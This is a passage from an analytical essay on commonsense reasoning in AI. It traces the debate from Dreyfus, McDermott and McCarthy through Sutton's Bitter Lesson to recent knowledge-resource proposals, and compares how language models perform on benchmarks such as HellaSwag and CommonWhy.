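Defenders of symbolic AI also replied, more simply, that nobody had proposed another way for a machine to be intelligent. Dreyfus admits that the first alternative he and his brother proposed, in which the brain stores something like holograms of past situations, was unconvincing. By 1992 they had a better one, a neural network that learns from examples of situations and responses without being given rules.

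Language models support this part of the argument, since they acquired far more common sense from examples than any program got from hand-written rules. They fit less well with Dreyfus's view that a sense of what matters requires involvement in human activity, because they learned mostly from text, without a body or a childhood. Written language evidently conveys much more of the everyday background than Dreyfus expected, although models need far more text to learn it than any group of people could write as separate facts.

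### How much everyday reasoning is deduction?

Drew McDermott had worked on logic-based AI before turning against it in *A Critique of Pure Reason*, published in 1987. He criticized the plan behind the Advice Taker and Cyc, which was to write down what people know and let a program draw conclusions by deduction. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. McDermott objected that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". For example, somebody who finds an empty soda cup may infer what caused it, but other causes would fit too. Reasoning from an effect to a likely cause is called abduction.

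His critique circulated before publication, and some of the replies date from October 1986. One in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), argues that the important question is which inferences a program can usefully make by deduction, however people reason. Someone who has never studied geometry can see by intuition that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but a program can prove it, and AI would be much worse off without that proof. The reply adds that deductive theories of new subjects take many years of slow work, and that everyday physics should be no exception.

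The hardest test for this approach was a very short story about a man called Fred, which McDermott and Steve Hanks had used to show that the usual way of handling exceptions could fail:

1. Fred is alive and a gun is loaded.
2. Somebody waits for a moment.
3. Somebody fires the gun at Fred.

Suppose a program is told that a gun is loaded, that some time passes, and that the gun is then fired at Fred. It is given a rule that shooting a person with a loaded gun kills them, and a default rule that things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens. It therefore looks for the account with the fewest abnormal changes. In the obvious account, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In another, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each account contains one abnormal change, so the default rule doesn't favor the obvious one.

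McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) reports that his group had already found two solutions, both of which give priority to earlier events. Roughly, the program first assumes that nothing changed during the wait, so the gun is still loaded when somebody fires it. McCarthy expected McDermott to raise more problems, some of which might take years to solve. The episode supports both men, because logic could handle the story, but specialists needed months to make it work for three sentences that any child understands.

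McCarthy also conceded that deduction is only part of everyday reasoning. His example is somebody who works out the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the top and timing the fall with a watch, using the formula

*s* = ½ *g* *t*²

where *s* is the height, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. With a fall of 3 seconds, *s* is ½ × 9.8 × 3² ≈ 44 metres. The formula does only the last step. The person first has to see that this formula applies, and also has to know when to start and stop the watch. McCarthy assigns those decisions to common sense.

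Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott in a published commentary, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought the critique didn't go far enough. They pointed out that deduction can show whether a step is valid but doesn't suggest which step to try or which of several plans is better. They would use logic to show people how a conclusion follows after some other method has found it.

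McCarthy's notes end by challenging critics to find a method that is much better than logic "and isn't just logic in disguise". Logic was "the only game in town" in 1986, but language models have since met much of this challenge. They answer everyday questions far better than any logical system, and they don't work by applying stored axioms. McCarthy also bet that anyone who tried to express general common sense in a form that people could share would end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models don't settle that bet, because their knowledge isn't in such a form.

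### Finding the right facts

Even a program with a complete store of facts would still have to find the few it needs. The notes *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus, 1998) illustrate this with a children's story in which Janet wants to give Jack a kite. Jack may already have one, in which case he will make her take it back. A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite. A program might need the fact that people don't want two of the same thing, but it is hard to say where to file this, because it isn't specifically about birthday parties, household objects or gifts. The rule also fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child with too many marbles.

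Dreyfus reported different numbers, from 100,000 to 10 million, for how many facts Minsky once thought a machine would need, so none of these figures is very reliable. A larger collection makes the relevant facts harder to find, so the objection doesn't depend on the number.

Some arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Lenat and Marcus's example of the smiling parent used six rules. The number of ways to choose six statements from a million is about

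10³⁶ / 720 ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

A computer that checked a billion of these sets of six statements every second would need about three million times the age of the universe to check them all. A program can instead start with one relevant statement and build a chain, adding only statements that share a term with the previous one. If each statement has 100 such neighbours, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, chains of six to check, which takes ten seconds. With 1,000 neighbours, it takes more than eleven days. Very well-connected terms like "person" can easily give statements that many neighbours. The mathematician James Lighthill blamed this "combinatorial explosion" for many of AI's disappointments in the early 1970s.

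Bobrow and Stefik illustrate the problem with McDermott's own question of whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. The answer depends on how wire bends, how big the holes in keys are and what might make a key slip off. McDermott would put general theories of shape and materials into one store and use deduction to combine them. Bobrow and Stefik call this kind of hope "a bit of a pipe dream". They propose dividing a problem into smaller ones, each with its own search method and its own store of relevant knowledge. Somebody then has to put each piece of knowledge in the right store, and Bobrow and Stefik think people can find out what is missing only by running the program and watching it fail. Cyc's contexts and special-purpose modules follow much the same approach, and they needed the same continual work from specialists.

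A language model calculates an answer from the words of the question, without separately searching a list of facts. Training has adjusted this calculation so that a mention of keys and paper clips brings in what people usually write about both. The time needed to answer depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how many facts the model learned in training. In practice this has been the most successful approach to the relevance problem so far, but someone who doubts an answer has nothing definite to check.

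### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader argument in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He describes a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that can use more computing power, usually search or learning, overtakes the hand-built one. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His main premise is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving after the experts have run out of things to add.

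Cyc and ConceptNet fit the pattern well. In the question-answering contests, for instance, larger language models soon outscored smaller ones that used ConceptNet. But Sutton's examples, such as winning a game or recognizing a word, give a general method a clear score to practise against, which everyday reasoning rarely does.

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 with *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that learning systems also contain a lot of human design. For example, people chose the structure of the networks that transformed computer vision so that they would recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also reject the idea that "scaling is all you need", citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. They favour systems that combine neural networks with symbols.

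It is also unclear how well language models illustrate the lesson. They use enormous computing power, but they learn from text that people wrote, so they depend on human knowledge. Sutton made this point in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to do better. His argument is therefore stronger against having people choose and format facts one by one than against using human knowledge in general. It also concerns only performance, so it doesn't apply to people who want a knowledge base for other reasons.

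### A record that people can check

An important reason to write knowledge down is that people can inspect a stored fact, correct it and trace it to its source. Chaudhri and colleagues base their 2025 proposal on this, defining a knowledge resource as curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. Their definition includes graphs, rules, causal diagrams and even unambiguous English.

They argue that such a resource beats learning from data where the rules are already known or where mistakes are serious, as in calculating income tax. They also cite questions such as the distance between Chicago and Tokyo, and 3 to the power 73. These examples show the value of exact methods, but a map database and a calculator can answer them without common sense. They also claim that people easily beat chatbots at arithmetic, but this relies on a 2023 study of ChatGPT and is out of date.

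Two of their other examples are closer to everyday knowledge. Robots need to know how the world works and what ordinary tasks involve, and at present each project assembles this knowledge for itself. Programs that look for false statements need trusted facts to compare them with. The resource they want to build would have these features:

- An open licence, since they think Cyc's restrictions kept other researchers from using it.
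- A source and a context for each piece of knowledge. The source could be text, an image or a video.
- Formal languages richer than triples, such as Lean, which mathematicians use to write proofs that a computer can check.
- A shared core of knowledge about time, space, causes and human psychology, much of which researchers have already formalized.
- A website modelled on Hugging Face, where people share AI models. Engineers could try out a module there or install it with a single command.
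- A nonprofit foundation to run it, perhaps starting as a virtual institute.

Language models could write down knowledge from their training data, interview experts and translate plain English into formal statements. Automated checks would then look for contradictions, and people would review the results. This could avoid Cyc's largest expense, though human review could easily become the new bottleneck. Reviewing 30 million statements at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years.

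Chaudhri and colleagues are mostly specialists in this kind of work, and their paper reports a consensus among workshop participants rather than an experiment. They also worry about who would do the work, because academic jobs and student numbers in the field are falling. Traceability is less useful when the source is poor. ConceptNet records who supplied an assertion, but the assertion may still be false, and few users are likely to check who that was.

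In a survey reported by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 61.8 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought human-level reasoning would need at least half symbolic methods (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students, and slightly over 55 per cent chose to answer these questions, so the figure represents about 160 of roughly 260 people. Of those who answered, 24.8 per cent put the minimum at 75 per cent or more, 38.2 per cent put it at 25 per cent or less, and the remaining 37 per cent must have chosen about half.

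The result is weak support for a commonsense knowledge base. Most respondents work on topics related to reasoning, and it isn't clear what a percentage of symbolic methods would measure. A system that called a calculator or a proof checker would also be partly symbolic, without storing any everyday facts. Respondents had a loose idea of reasoning, since only 23.7 per cent thought it required a formal system and 37.4 per cent thought it required guaranteed correctness. But 77.5 per cent said a reasoning process must be able to incorporate knowledge. They answered between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so their answers don't account for what models have done since.

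### Choi's mixed view

Yejin Choi, who worked on ATOMIC, COMET and symbolic knowledge distillation, argues in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022) that commonsense knowledge is worth writing down, but in ordinary language rather than logic, and mainly to teach neural networks.

One of Choi's examples is a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters in a tunnel. Although the two figures are identical, people see at once that one is chasing the other, and they guess that the chaser is hostile and the other frightened. Nobody could list all such inferences for every possible picture in advance. Choi therefore thinks a system has to generate them as needed, which a neural network can do and a fixed graph can't.

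Choi doesn't think that larger models alone will be enough. In a 2023 TED talk, Choi compared relying on them to trying to reach the Moon by making the world's tallest building a little taller each time. The talk included questions that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got wrong. When asked how long thirty pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, GPT-4 answered thirty hours instead of five.

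Among the views that leave a role for written facts, Choi's had the best experimental support in 2021, because the small models improved when they were trained on graphs. If a graph is used only for training, the program never has to look anything up, which solves the relevance problem. But this gives up much of what Chaudhri and colleagues want, because nobody can inspect or correct a fact once the model has learned it.

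### What language models can do without a graph

Older tests of everyday reasoning no longer show much difference between strong models and people. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, in which a program chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description, and people score about the same. On WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, like the one about the police and the demonstrators, GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent and people about 94. Other tests ask about physical tasks, such as how to find something lost on a carpet (put a hair net over the end of a vacuum cleaner), about people's motives and feelings, or about which of two events caused a third. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) describes recent models' performance on tests about general concepts like these as near-ideal.

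High scores on tests of common sense may overstate how much of it a model has. In *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), Ernest Davis surveyed 139 such tests, of which 102 used text and the rest used images, video or simulated environments. He concluded that the tests were often flawed and left many aspects of common sense untested, and that nobody had a reliable way to measure how much of it AI systems had. In 2022 the data company Surge AI examined a sample of questions from the HellaSwag test and found errors in 36 per cent of them, including garbled text and "correct" answers that were no better than the wrong ones. A score of 95 per cent on such a test suggests that a model has learned patterns in the test's answers as well as what is sensible.

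Chaudhri and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Winograd schema challenge, the pronoun test that inspired WinoGrande. Its designers meant it to require common sense, but researchers built programs that did well without any explicit common sense. This counts against the programs only if the test was meant to check for written-down knowledge, since a program that resolves the pronouns correctly makes some use of the relevant knowledge, whatever its form. Davis's criticism also applies to low scores, since a model can lose marks for giving a good answer to a bad question.

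*CommonWhy* is a harder test, with 15,000 questions that ask why something is so. One asks why Katarina Barley, a German politician, wouldn't need a visa to watch the 2024 Champions League final in London. An answer *a* is correct if, together with the relevant facts *F* and a general rule *R*, it leads to the effect *E* in the question:

(*a* ∧ *F* ∧ *R*) ⇒ *E*

Here *E* is the statement that Barley needs no visa. *F* includes the location of the match, and *R* is the rule that people need no visa for a country that exempts citizens of their own country. The answer, *a*, is that Barley is a German citizen and Germans are exempt. Deduction can check a proposed *a*, but finding *a* takes the kind of inference McDermott thought deduction couldn't supply.

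The researchers built the questions in three steps:

1. GPT-5.1 wrote general rules, modelled on rules that people had extracted from older tests, and two people kept only those they both thought valid.
2. The researchers turned each rule into a question and filled in real people, places and events from Wikidata.
3. Two people listed other possible reasons for each case, and the researchers kept those that both had found.

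Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each answer matched one of the listed reasons, and the table gives the percentage that did. Half of the questions concern people and things with few facts in Wikidata, and half concern better-known ones.

| System | Less-known subjects | Better-known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 46.2 |
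| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.1, correcting its claims from Wikidata | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.1, turning the question into a database query | 18.5 | 20.5 |

The scores are low for models that do well on older tests, but they probably understate what the models knew. A valid reason that only one of the two people thought of isn't on the list, so a model that gives it gets no credit. The questions also go beyond common sense as Davis defines it, since few seven-year-olds know the visa rules for German politicians.

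The table includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't show how often the newest ones fail. Newer models do correctly answer some questions that older ones got wrong, such as Choi's clothes question. But many published texts now discuss that question, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model would handle a similar problem in a form it hadn't seen.

### Missing facts and unused facts

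A knowledge graph is an obvious remedy only when a model gives a wrong answer because it lacks a fact. GPT-4's training text surely contained enough about laundry to show that clothes on a line dry at the same time, so a triple about drying would probably have added nothing new. GPT-4 got the question wrong because it looked like a proportion problem.

The results of *CommonWhy* support the same conclusion. Toroghi and colleagues used the same general rules for less-known and better-known subjects, so any difference in results should come mainly from knowledge of the particular subjects. For the five models without a graph, that difference was 0.6 to 4.2 points, while the models got 31 to 61 per cent of the answers wrong. If the number of facts in Wikidata is a reasonable guide to how much a model's training text covers a subject, missing facts explain only a small part of the failures.

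Adding the facts also helped very little. Wikidata contains all the particular facts that the questions require, but when GPT-5.1 compared its claims with Wikidata, it scored 1.8 points higher on better-known subjects and 0.9 points lower on lesser-known ones. Turning the question into a database query did much worse, because a query can retrieve a person's citizenship but not the unstated rule that makes it relevant.

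How the researchers made the test is perhaps the most telling evidence about ConceptNet's original purpose. They got the everyday rules, which ConceptNet's builders had expected to provide, from a language model and had people check them. They took the facts about particular people from a graph because they thought the model was too likely to invent them.

A written record was still useful for checking. Toroghi and colleagues split the answers that counted as correct into single claims and looked for support for each in Wikidata, and then in Wikipedia if necessary. The score is the share of claims with support:

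*f* = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims)

If one of an answer's five claims is invented, the answer scores 0.8. The models' scores were modest, and lower for less-known subjects, so even answers with the right reason often contained false details. Anyone who relies on a model's explanation needs a way to catch such errors, even if the model has good common sense.

The strongest argument for the resource that Chaudhri and colleagues want is that programs could check claims against it, but everyday claims are harder to check than someone's citizenship. ConceptNet would be poorly suited to this because a missing triple is no evidence against a claim, and a general triple about birds could lead a program to reject a true statement about a penguin.

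Chaudhri and colleagues want to judge foundational knowledge partly by whether it improves performance on a set of tasks. A fair trial of an everyday-knowledge resource would give a current model new questions with and without the resource, then count both the mistakes the resource catches and the true statements it makes the model reject.
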